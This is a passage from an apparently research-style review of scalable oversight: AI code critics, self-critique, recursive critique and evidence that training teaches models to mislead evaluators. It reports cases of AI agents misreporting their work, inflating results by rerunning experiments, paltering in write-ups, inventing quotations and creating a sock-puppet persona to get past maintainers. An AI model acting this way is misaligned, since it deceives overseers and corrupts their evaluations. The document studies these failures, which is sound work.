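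A person can filter out some of the false claims. In the "team" condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, though still more than critiques by unaided contractors. Raters preferred the team's critiques to unaided ones in 60% of cases, which is statistically hard to distinguish from the 63% for CriticGPT alone, so these ratings give no evidence that adding a person made the critiques better overall.

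### Better critiques and better verdicts

McAleese and colleagues have strong evidence that their critic model found more bugs than people did. Their evidence that it helped people find more is weaker than it looks, because contractors who started with the critic's comments could match its coverage by leaving them unchanged. Finding more bugs also may not make people more accurate at judging which answers are right.

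The researchers measured the accuracy of people's verdicts only in an appendix experiment, where the critiques did not significantly improve it. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running any code. The researchers suspect that the critic was outmatched. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so they had sampled many solutions to find one that passed, but they showed contractors only one critique of each solution. They also used an early critic without the search. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger critic could do, but it is a reason not to treat better critiques as proof of better verdicts. Later studies measured verdicts more directly, mostly with weaker AI models as judges.

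The study also did not test whether models trained on the improved ratings write better code. McAleese and colleagues consider this the ideal test but found it too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better training, but warn that critics may introduce consistent biases of their own.

A small controlled experiment with assisted reviewers had less encouraging results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues, mostly maintainability problems, in small Java and Python programs. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews, some on their own and others starting from a review by GPT-4. Reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had reported, but they found a median of 50% of the planted issues with or without its help. With GPT-4 they reported more minor issues and saved no time. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had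 flagged and found hardly any of the planted issues it had missed.

In a third condition, developers received a list of exactly the planted issues, presented as the work of an AI. They usually reported every issue on the list, so a better critic would have led to better reviews. But the list contained no false findings, so the experiment cannot show whether reviewers who trust a very good critic still catch its mistakes.

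### AI reviewers in everyday use

By late 2025, AI code review had become routine. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment and describe its successor. The new reviewer, part of OpenAI's GPT-5 generation of coding models, can search a project's whole codebase and run its code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Training it specifically to review code improved it further.

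OpenAI put precision before recall, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues weigh the benefit of a correct comment against the cost of checking it and the harm of a false alarm. If a comment is correct with probability $p$, a correct comment saves $S$, checking any comment costs $V$, and a false alarm costs a further $F$, then the comment is worth making when

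$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

With illustrative values of 1 for $V$ and 2 for $F$, a comment about a bug that would cost 10 must have at least a 25% chance of being right, while about 3% is enough for a bug that would cost 100. Automated checks during training take no developer time, so OpenAI tunes them to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms. So the best balance between found and invented flaws, which the 2024 study left open, depends on who or what reads the critique.

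Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for code written by people. When the reviewer had less time to think, its recall of known bugs also fell faster on model-written code. These results hint that model-written code is harder to review, although the two kinds of code differ in other ways.

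Other tools have had very different receptions. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers on the code-hosting site GitHub acted on between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool, and on 60% of valid human ones. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI agents and 56.5% of those suggested by people. By contrast, *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. The same paper stresses that developers can close a comment without fixing the problem. They can also ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one, so these rates are a poor substitute for precision.

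Anthropic reports unusually high precision for its own AI code reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of its pull requests (proposed code changes) that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% when the company adopted the tool. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure depends on how well the engineers checked, and they would be least likely to mark a false finding that looked plausible. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% said they check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid, but this figure does not measure how well they check.

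### The bugs that AI reviewers miss

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured recall on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, named the bug among its top five findings in 47.7% of these changes, and Claude Opus 5, from July, did so in 71.9%. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on private company code, where reviewers more often need knowledge of the wider project.

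Part of Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.6 comes from reporting more findings, which can catch more bugs but also add false ones. Opus 5 reported about 6.3 findings per review and Opus 4.6 about 2.3. When only each model's top finding counts, Opus 4.6 scores 36% and Opus 5 scores 42%. The benchmark checks whether a review finds the known bug, not whether its other findings are true, so it doesn't measure how many of the additional findings were invented.

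More information alone would not have fixed most of the failures. Across all runs, the agents opened the file containing the bug 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the change description both stated that it worked as intended.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of them, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half. Adding the two assumes that people would review just as carefully with an AI review in front of them and would accept every correct finding. The narrowed attention that Tufano and colleagues observed is a reason to doubt the first assumption.

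Recall also varies widely between benchmarks. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that the strongest systems they tested found about a third of known defects and that Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The two benchmarks use different bugs and agents, so neither gives a general detection rate.

None of these results gives the accuracy of an accept-or-reject verdict, which is what a rating in training requires. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this accuracy for three Claude 5.5 models. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviews to approve code. The models reviewed 90 patches that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All the patches passed a standard benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed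 stricter tests.

| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 63.5% |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 74.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 64.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 71.2% |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 58.1% |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 68.8% |

The reviewers rejected few right patches but accepted many wrong ones. More effort helped every model, and at high effort the largest model, Opus, was the most accurate. A Claude model that checked the labels judged that for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the stricter test checked for behaviour that the original request did not require. Some acceptances of these patches may therefore have been correct, and the measured rates of false acceptance may be too high. Without these patches, the sample is too small to confirm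 that more effort helps.

### Doubled output and a flat revert rate

The largest study of AI review inside a company covers a software firm that in June 2025 set out to double its developers' output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Each reviewer's load doubled too, and the company coped mainly by automating review:

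| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews per month as before but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Even so, reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks.

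He and colleagues estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This is fairly good evidence that the company did not start shipping large amounts of visibly broken code. If AI reviewers had been approving bugs that quickly broke the product, reverts should have risen faster than pull requests.

But developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a problem, traced it to that change and decided to undo it instead of patching it. The rate therefore leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, bugs that developers fixed in some other way, and code that works but is hard to maintain. Rapid growth also lowers the rate for a while, because the reverts in a given month undo changes from earlier, less busy months. And since the company changed how it wrote and reviewed code at the same time,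 a flat rate cannot show how accurate the AI reviewers were, because they may have caught many bugs or the code may have contained fewer.

Reverts also depend on people paying attention to the code, and that attention has declined well beyond this one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests, and 46% as many on those with no detectable AI use, as they had on pull requests in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in use. When people scrutinise changes less before merging them, subtle bugs are more likely to go unnoticed, and unnoticed bugs don't raise the revert rate.

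## Self-critique and whether a model will report its own flaws

CriticGPT was a separate model trained to criticise programs written by ChatGPT. If a model could report the flaws in its own answers, its evaluators would have a critic that improved as the model did. A model can use self-critique to revise its answer before anyone sees it, or it can give the critique to the evaluator as evidence. Only the second use can directly affect the evaluator's accuracy, because revision improves the answer without making the evaluator better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

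### Finding flaws in summaries

The main study is *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

The models learned by imitating people. Contractors first wrote summaries, then criticised summaries written by a model trained on their work, and finally judged which of the next model's critiques were helpful. The training data included about 15,000 human-written critiques of summaries. A single model learned to write summaries, estimate whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques, estimate whether a critique was helpful, and revise summaries, so the critic had the same abilities as the summary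 writer.

The researchers then asked contractors to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques by the model. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Contractors who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Most of the flaws they reported came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

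These contractors might have accepted whatever the model suggested. The sabotaged summaries provide a partial check, because the person who hid the flaw could say whether others had found it. Contractors found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the model's help. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The people who hid the flaws judged 73% of the unaided critiques and 71% of the assisted ones to be valid, so the extra critiques were not mostly false alarms.

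Assistance also made contractors harsher. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The lower ratings may be more accurate, but there were no known correct ratings to compare them with.

In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues came closer to measuring the accuracy of verdicts by asking people which of two summaries was better. They treated the combined choice of five unaided people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single evaluator significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only a small improvement, which could have been due to chance. Similarly, critiques in the CriticGPT study exposed more flaws without clearly improving people's choices between two answers.

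People could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes, so the task left little room for improvement. In OpenAI's post about the study, Leike, Wu and colleagues wrote that finding the limits of assisted evaluation would require tasks that are much harder for people to evaluate.

### Harder to criticise and better at criticising

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of increasing ability. The share of summaries in which contractors found nothing to criticise rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. Even among summaries in which people had found a flaw, critics were less likely to write a helpful critique when a stronger model had written the summary.

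Stronger models were also better critics, and this effect was larger. Let $h(p, c)$ be the share of flawed answers by a proposer of ability $p$ for which a critic of ability $c$ writes a helpful critique. In the study, $h$ fell as $p$ rose and rose with $c$. When a model of ability $s$ criticises itself, both change together, and the overall effect is

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,h(s,s) = \frac{\partial h}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial c}.$$

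The first term on the right is negative and the second is positive. Their sum was positive on the summarisation task, so stronger models gave helpful critiques of a larger share of their own flawed summaries. The positive term is present only if the critic improves too, so a developer who upgraded the proposer but kept an old critic would get only the negative term.

This is direct evidence that models can get better at critique faster than their mistakes get harder to spot, though it comes from models trained only by imitation. Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think the trend is fundamental, and they don't know whether it would survive reinforcement learning of both the answers and the critiques. The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks with known answers, including adding six-digit numbers and putting words in alphabetical order. Even the best model's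 critiques of summaries were helpful much less often than people's.

The measure also misses flaws that neither the contractor nor the critic finds, so a flawed summary can look perfect. Such flaws may be more common in the work of stronger models, in which case the true trend could be less favourable than the measured one.

### Recognising a flaw without stating it

If a model recognises a flaw but doesn't state it, the evaluator may not learn of it. Suppose a council report says that engineers closed a bridge because it had failed an inspection, and a model's summary says they closed it for planned repairs. When asked whether the summary has a flaw, the model gives a 90% probability that it does. When asked what the flaw is, it writes that the summary should mention the bridge's age. The evaluator, who has not read the report, considers this omission trivial and approves the summary.

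The evaluator learned nothing about the real error, although the model's score indicated a problem. Showing her the score would give her a reason to read the report, but she still wouldn't know where to look. If she rejected the summary because of the score alone, the model would in effect be making the decision.

When a model leaves flaws unstated, evaluators can accept wrong answers. For example, a model might give a high flaw score to 80 out of 100 wrong summaries but state a flaw that the evaluator can confirm for only 50 of those 80. An evaluator who rejects a summary only after confirming a flaw would accept the other 50 wrong summaries, including 30 that the model had scored as flawed.

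To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: producing a good answer, recognising a bad one, and putting into words what is wrong. They had a model write two answers to the same question and selected one in different ways. To measure recognition, they kept the answer with the lower flaw score. To measure critique, they had the model criticise both answers, asked a person how valid and severe each criticism was, and kept the answer with the less serious problem. The baseline was an answer chosen at random. If a method selects the better answer with probability $q$, its choice beats a random pick from the same pair with probability

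$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{q}{2},$$

counting a tie as half a win. This gives 50% for a method that guesses and 75% for one that always chooses correctly.

On summaries, flaw scores and critiques both selected better answers than chance, but flaw scores did better. The difference was about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. So stronger models criticised more of their own flaws, but the gap between the flaws they recognised and the flaws they stated did not close. Showing people eight critiques of each answer worked better than showing one, but not as well as using the flaw score.

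Among the artificial tasks, flaw scores did better than critiques on a logic puzzle but worse on addition and reading questions. Part of the explanation may be that a critic can raise a doubtful objection and let the checker decide whether it is right, which the flaw score does not allow.

The gap does not prove that models withhold explanations they could give. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might have learned to associate a particular contractor's writing style with mistakes. Its flaw score would then be informative even if it had detected no particular error. People can also tell that a photograph shows a cat and not a dog without being able to explain why. Training might get a model to explain more of what it recognises, but some of the gap may remain because there is no checkable reason to give.

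### Critiques of critiques

A critique can be hard to judge, so *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes criticising the critique. For example, checking a reviewer's claim that one step of a long proof fails may be easier than checking the whole proof. If each level is easier to judge than the one below, an evaluator could supervise work that is too difficult to judge directly.

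In this method, a critic reads two answers to a question and gives its own answer with reasons. A critic at the next level reads two such critiques along with the original answers, and again gives its own answer. Unlike a judge in a debate, a critic does not have to side with either answer it reads.

Wen and colleagues first tested this with 32 people on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In mathematics, people answering alone were right 66% of the time, compared with 83% for people comparing two answers and 91% for people comparing two critiques. The gains were smaller on the other four sets.

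But a critique of critiques draws on the work of five people, so it should be compared with five people's votes, or with a vote among critiques that took the same total effort. On mathematics, it beat the better of these votes by four percentage points. On each of the other four sets, its advantage was one question or less. On two of the sets, adding another level of critique gave results 2.6 and 3.9 points better than voting. So most of the improvement seems to come from pooling several people's work, and little from critiques being easier to judge.

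The researchers then showed people answers and critiques from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, on questions that the models answered better than the people did. They used one version with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions and model | Model alone | Person alone | Person with two model answers | Person also with two critiques | Person also with two critiques of critiques |
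|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small | 46 | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, large | 63 | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, small | 52 | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, large | 66 | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

Most of the benefit came from seeing two answers. The model's critiques of those answers raised human accuracy in three of four cases and lowered it in the other. A further level of critique lowered accuracy in three cases and raised it in one. On both sets of questions, the larger model's critiques added less to accuracy than the smaller model's, whereas they should add more if stronger models make evaluators more accurate. However, the differences amount to only a few questions and could easily be chance.

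When models did all the evaluating, critiques at any level were mostly no more accurate than the models' first answers. Results from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 show why. It reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when given one right and one wrong answer, little better than picking one at random, and 1.1% of the time when given two wrong answers. A model that makes the same mistake twice is very likely to repeat it in its critique, and an evaluator who relies on that critique will get no warning of the mistake.

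### What training has changed

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already found that models correct their own reasoning poorly without outside information. Saunders and colleagues had reported better results on summaries, which their larger models could improve using their own critiques. One likely reason is that a model can compare a summary with the original text, but in a reasoning problem it can often rely only on its own reasoning.

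Saunders and colleagues also had a model revise summaries without writing critiques. When they kept the best of several revisions, the results were at least competitive with critique-based revision. A model can therefore improve its answers without reporting what was wrong with them.

Training has since made self-checking more useful. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared models trained to solve mathematical problems with models trained only to verify their own solutions. Across six benchmarks, the models trained to verify solved about as many problems as the others, and sometimes more, while writing less. This weakens the 2023 conclusion as a claim about what models can learn. But the measured gain is in the models' own answers, which does not show that an evaluator could use their verdicts to catch the remaining mistakes.

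*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is more relevant to evaluators because it concerns the quality of written criticism. DeepSeek trained a verifier to analyse mathematical proofs and score them. Experts then graded some of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used their grades to train a second checker, the meta-verifier, which looks for problems in an analysis and scores how accurate and well justified it is. DeepSeek added this score to the verifier's reward:

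$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ covers the form of the output, $R_{\text{score}}$ the score given to the proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ the quality of the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a verifier that gives a proof the right score for bad reasons receives little reward.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before. Its explanations improved without any change in how well it recognised bad proofs, which is the same distinction that the 2022 study measured. The better analyses may give readers better reasons to accept or reject a proof, but they don't help anyone who uses only the score.

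The size of the improvement is less certain, because the meta-verifier that measured quality also supplied the reward. Some of the increase may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly, which would be a form of judge hacking. Expert grades of the new analyses, or a test of whether they help readers judge proofs more accurately, would be stronger evidence.

In this case, expert grades used in training supplied the outside information that models lacked in 2023. This works where experts can tell a good critique from a bad one, but it becomes harder as the proofs go beyond what the experts can check.

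### When models favour their own work

Self-critique also fails if a model judges its own work too kindly, a tendency called *self-preference*. If the model gives all its answers the same bonus for familiar style, the bonus cancels out when it compares two of them, but it will accept some answers it should reject when it judges them one at a time. Shared blind spots are more harmful because they favour particular wrong answers, which distorts both kinds of judgement. An evaluator from a different model family may not favour the first model's style, but it can still share its blind spots if developers trained both models on similar data.

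Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra did not report a flaw in its own work. The model ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its report gave no hint of the actual cause, so a reader would have drawn a false conclusion.

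Owen and Bye (2026) describe a similar problem on a larger scale in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked agents to discover a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Owen and Bye warn in the article's subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

It is unclear in both cases whether the models had recognised the problem. Researchers could find out by asking the model separately whether its experiment was sound, as the 2022 study did with summaries. If GPT-6 Astra scored its own set-up as flawed, better training in reporting might have led it to warn the reader. If it did not, asking it for a critique would probably have produced the same mistaken account, and the evaluator would have needed to use another critic or check the raw runs.

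## The opposing case that models learn to convince faster than they improve

Pessimists expect misleading work like that of Epoch AI's agents to become more common and harder to detect, because a more capable model has more ways to win its evaluator's approval.

### Why approval can be cheaper than correctness

Suppose again that a model is right with frequency $x$, and that the evaluator accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The model can win more approval by being right more often or by getting more of its wrong answers accepted. If $a$ stays the same, small changes add up to

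$$\Delta\,\text{approval} \approx (a - b)\,\Delta x + (1 - x)\,\Delta b.$$

Suppose a model is right half the time on a hard task, and a hurried evaluator accepts 55% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Raising the model's accuracy by one percentage point would raise its approval rate by 0.15 points, while getting the evaluator to accept one percentage point more of the wrong answers would raise it by 0.5 points.

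The formula leaves out how hard each kind of gain is to learn, and that difference probably favours persuasion too. Solving harder problems may take abilities that the model lacks, but almost any model can write more confidently or cite more evidence. But a model that is nearly always right has little to gain from misleading anyone, because $1 - x$ is close to zero. The pessimistic case is therefore strongest when the model often fails a task and cannot easily learn it, and the evaluator does little better than chance.

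Researchers had measured the general pattern, known as *over-optimisation*, before ChatGPT existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used GPT-3 models and let a large reward model stand in for the truth, because human ratings were too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The true score first rose and then fell, even as the score under optimisation kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed

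$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's original ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $\alpha/\beta$ the answers are worse than with no optimisation at all. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better results. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

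A 2022 result counts against the view that more capable models find more of an evaluator's errors. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and the larger one exploited it about as much as the smaller one: the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about today's models.

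### Training that fooled human evaluators

A reward model's mistakes might be obvious to a person. To find out whether training also misleads people, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers from before and after training. (This is not the Wen group that tested critiques of critiques.)

In the reading task, which used QuALITY, a seven-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story debates, they could read the passage. In the programming task, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote solutions to competition problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and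 could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the reading model in two separate runs, one using a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other using a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. For programming, evaluators in a pilot mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a 0.59 correlation with human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

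Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but approval rose and the evaluators became less accurate:

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Incorrect verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

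In programming, approvals and incorrect verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. On the reading task with the specific reward, incorrect verdicts rose much more than approvals did. Because the answers' correctness stayed nearly constant, the evaluators must also have rejected more right answers, and they ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

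The evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, even though they worked at least as hard. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators made more errors after training, between 71% and 90% of them depending on the run.

Before training, the reading model often undermined itself, for example by starting with a defense of one answer and ending with a defense of the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their faulty reasoning was harder to notice. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more relevant and convincing. In one case it made up quotations full of economic figures about open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason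 to agree. It also picked real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer.

The trained model's programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote while failing most of the official ones. In one comparison, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the trained model's only 26.8%, yet the evaluator rejected the first program and approved the second. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their tests. It also avoided the kinds of mistakes they checked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

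Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement. These models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. This supports the explanation that flaws in the reward, not reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

### Whether the models could have learned to be right

The reading result depends on a training set-up with a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In the replication, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

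In the approval formula, the model could not raise $x$, so it could gain approval only by being more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to the newer Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model.

They also ran the newer model with the shortened stories. Its accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so they conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared. This is a strict definition, because it counts reward hacking only when accuracy falls. The 2024 study reported much the same pattern of rising reward and flat accuracy, and without human evaluators nobody knows whether this model had become more misleading.

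The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting off long inputs is common outside the largest companies, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people with too little time to check it. But the evaluators in their experiment did have the passage, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try not to give the model unanswerable questions.

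The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But most problems were intact, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

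The study shows that training can make a model's mistakes more convincing to people who are trying hard to catch them. Its figures for reading should not be taken as typical of RLHF. But a model given a task beyond its ability is in a similar position to one with most of the story missing, because neither can earn much reward by being right. Pessimists can reasonably worry that this situation will be common on problems that neither the model nor its evaluator can solve.

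### Persuasiveness and accuracy in stronger models

Stronger models can be harder to check even when nobody has trained them against the evaluator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models, from two billion parameters up to GPT-4o, solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Each model then judged solutions by all 15. As the solver became stronger, judges rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of its right ones.

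The judges' ability to reject wrong answers had no consistent relationship with problem difficulty, so stronger models' errors were probably less obvious in themselves, rather than just the result of harder problems. As a result, checking helped weaker models more. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions shrank by about three quarters.

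This is good evidence that false acceptance rises with the model's ability if the evaluator stays the same. Better judges usually helped, but with strong solvers GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than a much smaller judge. The judges had no critiques or opposing arguments, and all the models are now old.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could change the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults in conversations about political issues, and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinions by 3.5 points more on a 100-point scale than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In open models, selecting replies with a reward model trained to predict persuasion raised persuasion by 2.3 points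 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

In the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, and the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The decline in accuracy therefore seems to come from how developers trained and prompted the models rather than from greater capability.

False claims were not especially persuasive. The models changed more minds when they made more claims, but telling one model to invent information made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. People probably respond to the amount of evidence and rarely notice which parts are wrong. This is less worrying than a model learning to lie, but training on people's reactions would still reward making many unreliable claims.

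Counting false claims also misses *paltering*, misleading someone with true but selective statements. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that a shopping assistant's paltering harmed users' decisions more after RLHF than before, but its vague wording became less misleading.

Other experiments have directly measured how persuasion affects accuracy. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered people towards particular quiz answers more successfully than human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. It made people more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Both this result and the falling accuracy in consultancy are what we would expect when a skilled persuader faces no opponent.

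### Inflated research and gamed grades

The Epoch experiment shows similar behaviour in much newer models. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a better training method. When the models made little progress, both reran nearly identical experiments, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean.

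In this case, the transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that these methods did little or borrowed from earlier work. Few of the statements were directly false, so this was closer to paltering (misleading people with true statements) than to lying.

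Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. They also had no weaker models for comparison, so their results cannot show that overstatement grows with capability.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop both RLHF and debate, sees such behaviour as a warning of something worse. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports on his November 2026 lecture in Toronto, where he said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His example was a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. It posted malicious code on GitHub and, when the project's maintainers got in its way, created a second persona to pose as a user and vouch for the request.

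That is a single incident, and Christiano's forecast depends on much more than evaluators' accuracy. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### How much an opponent would change

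Optimists can reply that nearly all these studies measured only unaided evaluation. The evaluators in the 2024 experiment had no critic, the judges in Zhou and colleagues' study had no help, and nobody argued against the political persuaders.

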